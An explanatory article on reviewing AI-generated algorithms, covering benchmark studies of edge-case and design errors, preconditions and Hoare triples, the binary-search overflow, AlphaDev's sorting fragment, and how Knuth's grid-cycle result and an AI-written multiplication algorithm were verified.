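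Faults in graph algorithms also often appear at the point where the function returns. For example, a function that checks whether a road network contains a circular route might start in one town, follow each road once, and return true if a road leads to a town it has already visited. If it runs out of roads and returns false, it has ruled out a circular route only among the towns it could reach. The specification covers the whole network, which may include an island with a ring road and no bridge. The fix is to repeat the search from any unvisited town until none are left.

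When the start of the argument fails, the cause is often an empty input, as with the merging function that took item 0 of a list with no items. A failure in the step can be harder to spot because the input that exposes it may look ordinary. Suppose a function pays a sum in as few coins as possible by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it gets every sum from 1 to 5 right, but for 6 it takes a 4 and two 1s instead of two 3s. A reviewer finds this failure by trying to prove that taking the largest coin never leads to using more coins than necessary, since nothing on the checklist would lead them to test 6.

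### Checking the idea before the details

The coin function correctly implements a wrong idea, and there is some evidence that reviewers of generated algorithms should look for this kind of fault first. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 programming contest problems. Medalists from international contests then went line by line through 125 rejected programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants of similar rating. They labeled the cause of each failure, separating mistakes in the idea from mistakes in the code.

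o3-mini made 34 more errors of algorithm logic than the human contestants and 25 fewer errors of implementation logic. All the mistakes in setting up variables or in the format of input and output came from people. Because both groups contributed the same number of failures, these figures describe the mix of errors and not how often each group failed. Someone used to reviewing colleagues' code may start by hunting for small slips. With a program like o3-mini's, it would be better to begin by stating the idea in a sentence or two and looking for a counterexample, since no amount of boundary checking will rescue the wrong method.

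In a smaller study, *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 explain their solutions to 11 contest problems before coding them. A medalist who did not know which model wrote each explanation judged 15 of the 22 correct. Twelve of those 15 led to programs that passed the full official tests. None of the other seven did. Five used a wrong algorithm, and two used a correct but slow one. The study had only one judge and one contest, but it suggests that an expert can reject many bad programs before reading any code.

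The order of priorities may be different for code that has already survived some use. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, studied faults that developers blamed on AI, with at least two researchers reading and labeling each candidate. They found 54 wrong algorithms and 25 missing edge cases in conversations with chatbots, but 7 wrong algorithms and 13 missing edge cases in fixes to code that had already entered a project. The researchers attribute this difference to developers rarely committing code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. The second pair of numbers is small, but the pattern makes sense because a wrong algorithm often fails on the first realistic input, while a missing edge case can go unnoticed for months.

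o3-mini is also long overtaken. It solved 16.9% of the medium problems in LiveCodeBench Pro and none of the hard ones. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights, solved 78.2% of its LiveCodeBench Pro problems with a single attempt at each. According to the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), Seed 2.0 Pro reached gold-medal level in five university contests from late 2025, with up to eight attempts per problem. Zheng's team also found that 45 more of o3-mini's failures than of the contestants' went wrong on the sample inputs printed in the problem. o3-mini could not run its code, and an agent that can run it should catch most such errors. The balance between faulty ideas and faulty details may well have changed since.

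### What a count of "edge cases" measures

Estimates of how often models mishandle edge cases vary widely, partly because researchers assign causes to failures differently. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. They then read the generated code alongside the failed tests for the 114 tasks that all six models had failed.

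| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by all six models | Edge cases mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1 | 0 |
| MBPP | 378 | 2 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 35 | 1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 76 | 27 |

Edge cases contributed to about 3% of the shared failures on LiveCodeBench and 36% of those on BigCodeBench-Hard. A failure could have several causes, and on both benchmarks a flawed or incomplete algorithm was more common than a mishandled edge case. The types of task probably explain much of the difference. LiveCodeBench consists of contest problems, which normally state the range of every input. BigCodeBench-Hard involves files, tables and external libraries, where unusual inputs are harder to list. One of its tasks required a program to convert the files in a folder, and all six models wrote code that handled only the files at the top level and ignored subfolders.

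These results are also dated. *BenchEvolver* (2026) classed 57 of 80 hard problems from the same LiveCodeBench release as saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, used a program to run solutions to 315 contest problems and record whether each one failed to compile, crashed, ran out of time or gave a wrong answer. When they asked the models to write a plan first, wrong answers made up 92.0% of GPT-4o's failures (183 of 199) and 69.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's (80 of 115). Only one of the 314 failures exceeded the time limit.

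The gap between the two models is weak evidence about their logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 31 compile errors, which Jha and Jha link to long explanations that disrupted the format of its answers and sometimes hit the length limit. Excluding compile errors, wrong answers account for about 95% of both models' failures. But "wrong answer" covers both the coin function's bad idea and the binary search's missing candidate. A program that compares outputs cannot distinguish the two, so the 92.0% does not measure missed edge cases.

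The results also don't show that the solutions were fast. Each program faced at most three public tests, and Jha and Jha acknowledge that such light tests partly explain why almost no programs exceeded the time limit. Hadhoud and colleagues used the complete official tests for 83 problems and found that programs from some of the stronger models, most clearly the Claude models, exceeded the time limit disproportionately often. Wrong answers were still the main cause of failure overall.

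The most convincing way to establish why a program fails is to experiment on it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, studied DeepSeek-R1, whose first attempts solved only 5 of 80 contest problems. When a program seemed to have several faults, two members of a university's algorithm team repaired it until the contest website accepted it, then put the suspected faults back one at a time to see which ones made it fail. Design errors made up 28.6% of the errors they found and boundary errors 15.5%, including 8.7% for edge cases and input limits. One program had to find the odd one out in a grid of otherwise identical strings. It identified the usual string by comparing the first three cells of the top row, but a grid with two columns has no third cell.

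### Current models and unstated cases

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 212 real changes to open-source software. In each case, a developer's pull request had completed its task but introduced a defect that a later pull request fixed. The models received only the original task. The researchers then ran the tests from both pull requests to see whether each solution worked and whether it avoided the defect. On average, 11 models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. Claude Opus 5 did best on this combined measure, with 24.5%.

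The models could usually fix the defect once it was described to them. Five of them fixed it 91.2% of the time on average with a description and 19.9% without one. In one example, a library let users supply a function that processes a list of fields, and many users' functions returned a generator, a Python object that can be read through only once. The requested change made the library read the generator twice, and the second read returned nothing. Storing the values in a tuple fixes this in one line, but all 11 models missed it. An experienced Python reviewer would add "a sequence that can be read only once" to the checklist of input types.

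The researchers chose these 212 defects because the original developers and their reviewers had missed them all, so the percentages do not show that models overlook more than people do. The tasks also cover many kinds of software changes, not just algorithms, and the 11 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

Asking a model to consider edge cases helps, though not reliably. With instructions to consider cases that the task did not mention, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 18.4% to 31.6% and Claude Opus 5's from 24.5% to 32.5%, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 17.0% to 13.7%. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed its own work after finishing, its success rate rose to 35.8%, but the share of original tasks it completed fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. Anyone who asks a model to look for missing cases should therefore rerun the original tests afterwards.

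Models that only have to read code face a similar difficulty. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether programs could violate a stated property. Of their 1,217 wrong answers, 1,069 approved a program that did violate the property. The most common reason, at 44%, was that the model had not considered the input or path that caused the violation, although another model did most of the classification.

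### When leaving out a case is right

A program that fails on some input has a fault only if the specification permits that input, which is easy to check for contest problems. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the input is two strings of 0s and 1s, of lengths n and m, and the task is to find the fewest digits to change in the second string so that it appears inside the first. The problem specifies that 1 ≤ m ≤ n ≤ 1,000,000, so a solution that crashes on an empty string can still be correct.

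The reviewer can use the same line to find the boundaries that do matter. The second string can start at n − m + 1 positions, so a loop that tries only n − m of them skips the last one, and when m equals n it tries none. When n is at its upper limit of a million and m is half a million, comparing the strings digit by digit at every position takes about 250 billion steps, far too many for the three seconds allowed.

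Everyday requests are often imprecise. One BigCodeBench-Hard task required a program to go through the IP addresses in a range. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped the network and broadcast addresses, which by convention do not belong to individual machines, and failed the test. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and generally weaker model, took the request literally and passed. A network engineer might well have preferred Claude Sonnet 4's version. Sharifloo and colleagues note that many failures on this benchmark come from vague instructions combined with strict tests, so some of the 27 edge cases they counted may be disagreements about what the task required.

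If the specification doesn't define the result for an input such as an empty list, the reviewer should ask how the result will be used. The sum of an empty list is 0 by convention, because adding 0 to another list's sum doesn't change it. The average of an empty list is undefined, and a function that returns 0 for it could report a temperature of zero degrees for a day when the thermometer was broken, so stopping with a clear error is safer.

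Handling every possible input has drawbacks too. Each extra check is more code to read and can conceal a mistake elsewhere in the program. Patel and colleagues point out that their score does not penalize unnecessary precautions, so a model could do well on it and still write bloated code. Sometimes a check would defeat the purpose of the algorithm. Confirming that a list is sorted means reading every item, which is the work that binary search avoids, so the code should state this precondition rather than check it.

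## How does a reviewer find assumptions that nobody wrote down?

Most programmers know that binary search needs a sorted list, but most preconditions are less well known. To find them, a reviewer picks a line of code, asks what must be true for it to work, and traces that requirement back to the input.

### Working backwards from a line

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for this kind of reasoning in 1969. A Hoare triple,

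{P} S {Q},

means that if P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. If P is false, the triple promises nothing.

When S stores a value in a variable, a reviewer can derive P mechanically by replacing that variable in Q with the expression that S stores in it. Suppose S is `x = x - 1` and x must not be negative afterwards. Then Q is x ≥ 0, and the replacement gives x − 1 ≥ 0, so P is x ≥ 1. Someone who writes P as x > 0 has assumed that x is a whole number, because 0.5 is greater than 0 but becomes −0.5.

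The method also works on longer code. This function takes a vehicle's log, a list of readings that each hold a time and the distance on the odometer, and returns the average speed in kilometers per hour:

```python
def average_speed(readings):
    first_time, first_km = readings[0]
    last_time, last_km = readings[-1]
    hours = (last_time - first_time) / 3600
    return (last_km - first_km) / hours
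```

The last line divides by `hours`, so `hours` must not be zero. The line before it computes `hours` from the difference between the times of the first and last readings. The function therefore needs at least two readings, and the first and last must have different times.

Meeting those conditions prevents a crash but doesn't guarantee the right answer. The result is the average over the whole journey only if the first and last readings in the log come from the two ends of the journey. A reviewer doesn't need to require a sorted log, because the function doesn't use the readings in between. Even a reversed log works, since both differences change sign and the signs cancel. The times must be in seconds, because the constant 3600 converts seconds to hours. If they are in milliseconds, the function returns 0.06 for a car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour. The odometer must not have reset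 during the journey.

For each of these conditions, the reviewer asks whether the code checks it, whether it is documented, and whether every caller (any code that uses the function) guarantees it. The reviewer can read every caller if there are only three, but not if the function is in a public library, where some callers haven't been written yet. If the existing callers all guarantee a condition that nobody has written down, someone can later break the program by adding a caller that doesn't.

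### Common kinds of assumption

Some kinds of assumption come up again and again, and each leaves clues in the code:

| Assumption | Clue in the code | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The data are in order | A loop that compares only neighbors or skips part of a list | The merging function loses a booking |
| Values are unique | A name or number that serves as a dictionary key | A second Maria Silva overwrites the first |
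| A number is positive | Squares, square roots and divisions | An impossible input gives a plausible answer |
| A number stays within range | Sums and products of fixed-size integers | A large total turns negative |
| Numbers share a unit | A bare constant such as 3600 or 1000 | The answer is wrong by a fixed factor |
| Nothing else changes the data | A check followed by a change to shared data | Two programs act on the same old value |

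An input with the wrong sign can be hard to detect from the output. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examines a task to compute the area of a cone's sloping side, which is πr√(r² + h²) for radius r and height h. With r = 3 and h = 4, the answer is 15π, or about 47.1. With h = −4, the answer is the same because squaring removes the sign. A radius of −3 gives about −47.1, which somebody would probably notice.

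A model can omit a uniqueness requirement even when the request states it. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in which models write specifications and proofs as well as code, includes an example. The task description specifies that all the integers in two lists are unique, but the model wrote the precondition as "True", which accepts every input, including the list (1, 1).

Assumptions about shared data are especially hard to test. Suppose an account holds $100 and two programs each try to withdraw $80. Each program checks that the balance is at least $80 and then subtracts. If both checks happen before either subtraction, both withdrawals succeed and the account ends at −$60. A test that makes one withdrawal at a time will never reveal the problem.

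### The overflow that a proof missed

The line `mid = (low + high) // 2` in the earlier binary search is safe in Python, where whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows. The equivalent line in Java has the precondition that `low + high` is at most 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647, the largest value a 32-bit `int` can hold. If the sum is larger, Java in effect subtracts 2^32, and the result is negative.

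Suppose an array has 1.5 billion items and the target is near the end. On the first pass, `low` is 0, `high` is 1,499,999,999 and `mid` is 749,999,999. The target is further along, so `low` becomes 750,000,000. On the second pass, `low + high` should be 2,249,999,999, but Java stores −2,044,967,297. Halving that makes `mid` −1,022,483,648, and the program crashes because arrays have no negative positions.

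A reviewer working backwards from the line finds that it needs low + high ≤ 2^31 − 1. In an array of n items, neither position exceeds n − 1, so the sum is at most 2(n − 1). The condition can therefore fail only when n is at least 2^30 + 1, or about 1.07 billion.

People wrote this code long before language models. Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that his binary search for Java's standard library contained the fault for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had made the same mistake in *Programming Pearls* (1986), where he proved his binary search correct and then tested it, and nobody noticed for two decades. Bentley writes that the line sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true for mathematical integers but not for a 32-bit `int`. The difference had no practical effect in the 1980s because,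 as Bloch says, an array of a billion items was inconceivable.

One repair is `low + (high - low) / 2`. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the subtraction can't overflow, and the result lies between `low` and `high`, so the addition can't either. Bloch's post also suggested a repair for C, which he corrected 20 months later, in February 2008. The original C repair also contained an undocumented assumption, because it added two signed numbers and relied on the result of an overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined.

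### An assumption that saves an instruction

Some assumptions make code faster, and a good reviewer leaves them in. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that built short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Its routine for three values needed 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version.

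The routine receives three values, A, B and C. It first puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. A second fragment then moves A to its place:

| Output | Original fragment | AlphaDev's fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Middle | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Largest | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

Because B ≤ C, the smaller of A and B is also the smallest of all three, so the fragment can find the minimum without C, which saves an instruction. In a Hoare triple, the precondition P is B ≤ C, and the postcondition Q is that the outputs are the three original values in order.

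If a programmer copies the fragment into another program without the step before it, the input (3, 2, 1) gives min(3, 2) = 2, then max(min(3, 1), 2) = 2, then max(3, 1) = 3. The output is (2, 2, 3), which has lost the 1 and repeated the 2. In the full routine, the first step turns (3, 2, 1) into (3, 1, 2), which the fragment correctly sorts into (1, 2, 3). The original fragment also needs B ≤ C, since it leaves (1, 3, 2) unsorted, but it can never lose a value because it only swaps them.

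Testing the whole routine would not reveal this precondition, because the first step always makes the input meet it. During training, AlphaDev tested each candidate routine on every ordering of three values, and this one sorts them all.

The fragment is now in LLVM's C++ library, with a comment documenting the assumption that the second and third values are already in order. The library's routine for five numbers uses the fragment three times, and a reviewer can check the assumption for each use by reading a few lines. The line before the first use sorts the two values. For each later use, an earlier use of the fragment has put them in order, and no line in between changes either one.

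### When the code doesn't show what its author meant

Working backwards shows what a piece of code needs, but not which behavior its author wanted. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a C function that returns n + 1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into the obvious Python. The two versions can differ when n is already the largest `int`, because C leaves the result undefined while Python returns the next number. According to the article, nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing what its author expected. Perhaps n never gets that large, or another part of the program relies on what one particular compiler does.

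This criticism of the models is a little too harsh. C doesn't define the result in the overflow case, so the Python version matches the C version wherever C does define a result. The translation fails only if other code depends on the undefined case, and a reviewer can look for such code or ask about it. But none of the three models mentioned the difference, so a reviewer who didn't know both languages would have had no reason to look.

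The article's main case is Vendetect, a tool the article's author wrote to find code copied from one Git repository (a project's files and their history) to another. Vendetect crashed when a developer ran it, and Claude examined the error and blamed a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself). The diagnosis was reasonable, because deep recursion in Python can exhaust the memory set aside for function calls. Claude filed a detailed bug report and a pull request that rewrote the function as a loop.

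The author reviewed the pull request months after writing the function and found the explanation plausible. The crash was gone, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests were failing. The author knew that the inputs could never make this function call itself more than a few times, so the recursion had been safe. After restoring the old code, the author traced the crash to the developer's repository, which contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization. By default, macOS treats such names as the same, so Git reported an error. Vendetect passed that error on with a confusing trace of its own code, and the eventual fix was to make the message clearer.

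Vendetect relied on two assumptions: that the recursion stayed shallow, which was true, and that no two file names differed only in capitalization, which was false for this repository. Claude removed the first assumption and broke the program. This is a single case, and anyone who ran the unit tests would have seen that something was wrong. The author could also have told them that the function needed no repair, which the tests could not show.

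### Do models enforce the conditions in a request?

Most benchmarks do not measure how a program handles invalid inputs, because their designers remove those inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which extended two widely used benchmarks, wrote preconditions such as n > 0 as assertions (lines that stop a program if a condition is false) and discarded any test input that violated them. This is fair to the programs, but a program can then pass every test without ever receiving an invalid input.

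The benchmarks' own solutions make unstated assumptions too. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a task whose reference solution divides by zero when the list is empty. Of 80 different programs that an early OpenAI model wrote for this task, 61 also crashed on an empty list, 8 returned 0 and 11 returned something else. A reviewer can't use the reference solution to determine which behavior is right, because it crashes too.

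Lim and colleagues used the benchmarks' assertions to build invalid inputs. For each task, a solver (a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions) produced inputs that broke some of the preconditions and met the rest. The researchers kept an input only if the reference solution ran normally on it with the assertions removed. This left inputs like the cone of height −4, on which a program runs without an error unless it includes a check.

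Lim and colleagues then tested five open models on 364 tasks. Given the usual task descriptions, the models solved 75% to 82% of the tasks, but their programs rejected none of the invalid inputs. When the descriptions also stated the preconditions, the programs rejected 23% to 41% of them. Adding a few examples of invalid inputs raised this to between 49% and 53%, but the programs then failed more of the ordinary tests. For instance, the share of tasks Gemma 3 solved fell from 82% to 70%.

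The zero exaggerates the models' failure, because only a failed assertion or an explicit refusal counted as a rejection, and the usual descriptions didn't ask for either. Many of the preconditions also concern types, such as "the input is a string", which experienced Python programmers often leave unchecked. In one example, the description required the first input to be a non-empty string and the second to be a string of length one. The model's program checked both lengths but neither type. The 23% to 41% is better evidence, because in that test the models were given the conditions. All five models were small, with 12 to 15 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the study shows that stating a condition in a request does not guarantee that the code will enforce it.

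### How models fill the gaps in a vague request

Often the request doesn't state the condition, and the model has to guess. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks so that each had more than one reasonable reading. One task is to write a function that removes duplicate occurrences from a list. Given (1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5), a program could keep one copy of each number and return (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), or drop every repeated number and return (1, 3, 5).

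The researchers asked each model for five programs per task and compared them in pairs. On one set of 164 tasks, 14% of GPT-4's pairs gave different test results when the request was clear and 28% when it was vague. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure rose from 7% to 17%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the experiment suggests a simple technique in which reviewers generate several programs from the same request, run them on the same inputs, and look at where the results differ. Some differences will come from ordinary bugs, since programs also disagreed when the request was clear. Agreement proves little, since the three models in the Trail of Bits example all produced the same translation.

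Asking a model whether the request is ambiguous worked less well. The models flagged so many clear requests that only about half of their warnings were right. Each ambiguous request had a clear counterpart, so a model that flagged every request would also have been right half the time.

Models can also ask the user about missing details, but those tested often asked too few questions or the wrong ones. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 contest problems and let models ask questions before writing code. Recovering the details required about 1.6 questions per problem on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the problems from the full descriptions and 41.1% when it had to ask for the missing details. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than necessary, but many of them were not about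 the missing details.

The models usually asked about missing units and rounding rules. They rarely asked how to break ties, or whether updates happen one at a time or all at once. Some of these categories seem to contain only a handful of cases, so the exact rates aren't very reliable. But the pattern suggests that a reviewer should check order and shared data most carefully, where it's harder to notice that the request is missing a detail.

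At least one failure in the study occurred even though the request still contained the necessary information. The task was to write a program that manages a stack of 100 cards and performs at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. The request still mentioned the 100 cards, and a stack that starts with 100 has a card left to remove at each of the 100 operations. But the model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed.

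### Checking, documenting or removing an assumption

A reviewer who finds an assumption can ask the author to document it, check it in the code, or remove it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that hand part of their work to a language model, ranks constraints by what it takes to break them. Any mistake by the model can break a constraint that is only stated in the prompt, while only a bug in the check can break one that the code checks. The strongest constraints are those that the program's design makes impossible to violate. The same ranking applies to ordinary functions, with the caller in place of the model.

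Documentation doesn't slow the program down, but it works only if people read it and keep it up to date. In Vendetect, a comment stating the maximum recursion depth and the reason for it would have helped both Claude and the author. Models can draft such statements when asked. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) had models write formal specifications from descriptions of functions. When the prompt asked only for postconditions, 74% to 89% of the specifications held on the test inputs, but only 12% to 13% were sound when a verifier could choose other inputs. When the prompt also asked for preconditions, 67% to 81% were sound. A claim about a function's result is often false for some input that nobody intended, unless a precondition excludes that input.

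How long a check takes depends on what it has to examine. Checking that a cone's height is positive takes one comparison, so there is little reason to leave it out. Checking that a list is sorted before each binary search raises the running time of the search from O(log n) to O(n). If a program searched a list of a million items 100,000 times, checking before every search would take about 100 billion comparisons. Checking once, when the program builds the list, reduces the total to about 3 million, including the searches, provided nothing changes the list afterwards.

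When a full check would be too slow, a partial one may still catch common mistakes. C++ lets programmers supply their own comparison function for sorting, and an inconsistent one can produce a wrong order or make the sort read outside the list. LLVM's developers call a complete check of such functions "prohibitively expensive". Their library instead offers faster checks, including a debugging mode that confirms, each time the function puts a before b, that it doesn't also put b before a. The reviewer should also find out whether a check will run. Python skips every `assert` statement when run with the `-O` option, so a check that guards against bad data from users should raise an ordinary error instead.

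Removing an assumption protects even callers who never read the documentation. It takes one extra subtraction in Java's binary search and a sort in the merging function, and in AlphaDev's routine it would add back the instruction that the assumption saved. Removal also means changing code that may already work, and Vendetect lost its output through such a change.

Another program can change the bank account's balance immediately after the check, so checking more carefully doesn't help. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one program at a time check the balance and subtract from it. Other withdrawals from that account have to wait meanwhile, so the reviewer should make sure the program holds the lock only for those two steps.

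## How do experts check an algorithm that is new to everyone?

In the reviews described so far, the reviewer had something to compare the code with. SQLite's speed showed how long a lookup should take, and anyone who knew the quadratic 3SUM method could see that three nested loops were too many. In 2026, AI systems began to produce algorithms for problems that nobody had solved. Without a reference solution, a reviewer has to work out why the algorithm gives right answers, which inputs it works for, and how many steps it takes.

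How hard a new algorithm is to check depends on what it is claimed to do. Tests help a lot if it produces something a computer can inspect, such as a route through a network, but very little if its only novelty is speed on inputs too large for any computer.

### Three routes through a grid

In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks. Each point in an m × m × m grid has coordinates i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1. Knuth writes them side by side, so 021 means i = 0, j = 2 and k = 1. Three one-way arcs leave every point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, or returning it to 0 if it is already m − 1. The task is to split all 3m³ arcs into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once.

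Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by search for every m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule. Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. About an hour and 31 rounds of experiments later, it produced a short Python program that chooses each step with the help of s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. For the first route, the rule is:

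| Value of s | Coordinate to raise |
|---|---|
| 0 | i if j = m − 1, otherwise k |
| 1 to m − 2 | k if i = m − 1, otherwise j |
| m − 1 | k if i = 0, otherwise j |

Suppose m = 3 and the program starts at 022. The coordinates add up to 4, so s = 1. Since i is not 2, the program raises j, which goes from 2 back to 0. At 002, s is 2 and i is 0, so the program raises k and reaches 000. There s is 0 and j is not 2, so it raises k again and reaches 001. It continues through 011, 012, 010, 020 and 021, which completes the nine points with i = 0. At 021, s is 0 and j is 2, so the program raises i for the first time and moves to 121. After 27 steps it is back at 022.

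At every point, the other two routes each take one of the two remaining arcs, so the three routes never share an arc, whatever m is. The running time is also easy to check, because each step takes a few comparisons and any program has to list all the points anyway. The hard part is proving that each route visits all m³ points before returning to its start, since a rule like this could easily return too early.

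### From five runs to a proof

Claude ran the program for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and got three complete routes each time. Each run settles the question for its own grid, because a computer can follow the routes and count the points. Stappers then tried every odd m from 3 to 101. That makes 50 grids, the largest with 1,030,301 points, and about 40 million steps in total. The program worked on all of them, and he concluded that the problem was solved for odd m. Knuth thought this reasonable but still wanted a proof, because the tests don't cover odd m above 101.

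In his proof for the first route, Knuth follows the program from one point with s = 0 to the next. Among the points with i = 0, the program raises k once, raises j on each of the next m − 2 steps, then raises k once more, which brings s back to 0. Over these m steps, k rises by 2 and j rises by m − 2, which is the same as falling by 2 because coordinates wrap around at m. For m = 5, the values of j at successive points with s = 0 are 2, 0, 3, 1 and 4. When m is odd, steps of 2 reach every value of j before repeating any. The route therefore passes through m points with s = 0, spaced m steps apart, and covers all m² points with i = 0 before it raises i. Knuth uses similar arguments for the other values of i and for the other two routes.

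The same reasoning explains why the rule fails for even m. With m = 4, steps of 2 reach only half the values of j. Starting from 000, the program visits 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003 before returning to 000, which covers only 8 of the 64 points. The rule requires m to be odd, and someone who works through the proof finds the exact step that depends on this.

Knuth also investigated how far small tests can mislead. For m = 3, there are 11,502 routes that visit every point. He extended each one to larger grids using a fixed rule that depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or in between. Only 1,012 of them still worked for m = 5, and 16 of those failed at m = 7. The remaining 996 work for every odd m. Someone who tested only m = 3 and m = 5 could therefore have accepted a wrong rule. Any rule of this form that passes at 3, 5 and 7 is right for all odd m, so Claude's five runs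 were enough, though nobody could have known that before Knuth did the mathematics.

By March 4, within a week of Knuth's first draft, Kim Morrison had translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Knuth was glad, because he had been "getting more errorprone lately".

### Even grids

Knuth notes, citing a 1982 paper, that the case m = 2 is impossible. Claude made little progress on larger even numbers. Ho Boon Suan then used GPT-5.3-Codex to generate a different and much more complicated rule for even m from 8 upward, and tested it on every even m up to 200 and on random even values between 400 and 2,000. At m = 2,000, a grid has 8 billion points. GPT-5.4 Pro later wrote a 14-page proof that the rule always works, and Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude, found a considerably simpler rule for even grids.

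Ho's rule doesn't cover m = 4 or m = 6, but Stappers's search and Claude had both already found a solution for each. One solution is enough for a single grid, and a computer can check these instantly because they have only 192 and 648 arcs, respectively. Every m above 2 therefore has a solution.

### A multiplication method that its reviewer could only partly follow

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, published by Harvey and van der Hoeven in 2021, gives a method that takes O(n log n) steps, the bound Schönhage and Strassen had conjectured 50 years earlier. Specialists widely believed that no faster method was possible. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, one of which gives an algorithm that needs O(n(log n)^(1−ε)) steps, where ε is 2^−182.

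A programmer could test whether such an algorithm multiplies correctly, but its novelty is its running time. Only a proof can establish that improvement, because it is too small to measure. For numbers with 10^80 binary digits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the factor (log n)^ε differs from 1 by about one part in 10^54.

OpenAI's algorithm builds on known fast multiplication methods, which split each number into digits, apply a Fourier transform to both lists, multiply the transformed lists item by item, transform the result back, and carry. The transforms take most of the time. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains how OpenAI's algorithm speeds them up. The algorithm arranges a list whose length is a product of different primes as a box with one direction for each prime. For example, 15 values form a 3 × 5 rectangle. Transforming along one direction after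 another gives the transform of the whole list. OpenAI's algorithm instead works along all the directions at once, which turns much of the computation into Walsh transforms.

A Walsh transform places 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and combines them in pairs along one direction at a time, in k rounds. Two transforms need 2k rounds. The algorithm reduces this total only when k is large and it processes a vast number of cubes together. Otherwise, adding and subtracting partly finished cubes saves 2 rounds, but cubes can be combined only if they have been through the same rounds, and making them match takes 2 more.

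*On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, October 20, 2026) describes two weeks of very hard work reviewing the new algorithm. Harvey was unusually well placed to do this, because the algorithm builds on one from 2021 that very few people fully understand. Harvey tried to read the paper proposing the algorithm and two companion papers but soon gave up, then asked Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the main paper and kept asking questions. By the end Harvey understood a small fraction of it, enough to call the result plausible and to think that the bound has the right form. Harvey had not checked the proof in any serious detail and did not yet properly understand many parts of the paper.

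Harvey was also confident partly because Claude Fable 5.1 had judged the argument correct. Harvey expected that thousands of other AI instances had done the same, since otherwise somebody would have announced an error. This is weaker evidence than a specialist having followed the steps, and Harvey's wording ("possibly correct") was suitably careful. Harvey also could not simply ask the people who had released the paper, since as far as Harvey knew, most of them did not understand it either.

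Harvey argued that the result is not trivial, even though ε is tiny. All the work on fast multiplication between 1971 and 2021 removed a factor of log log n from the running time. However small ε is, (log n)^ε eventually outgrows log log n, so for large enough inputs the new improvement is far greater than the total improvement from those 50 years.

### The formal proof that Harvey wanted

A formal proof, for example in Lean, would have greatly increased Harvey's confidence if a Lean expert had checked the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code, and OpenAI retracted three of the papers without any because of a sign error.

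The condition about definitions matters because a theorem about running time depends on what counts as a step. Lean's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* sets the 2021 theorem as a challenge, which is to prove that a machine exists that multiplies any two numbers in O(n log n) time. Harvey and van der Hoeven used Turing machines with several tapes, while the Lean statement uses machines with several stacks. Two stacks can imitate a tape with only a constant-factor slowdown, so the change doesn't affect the O(n log n) bound, but confirming this takes a person who knows both kinds of machine.

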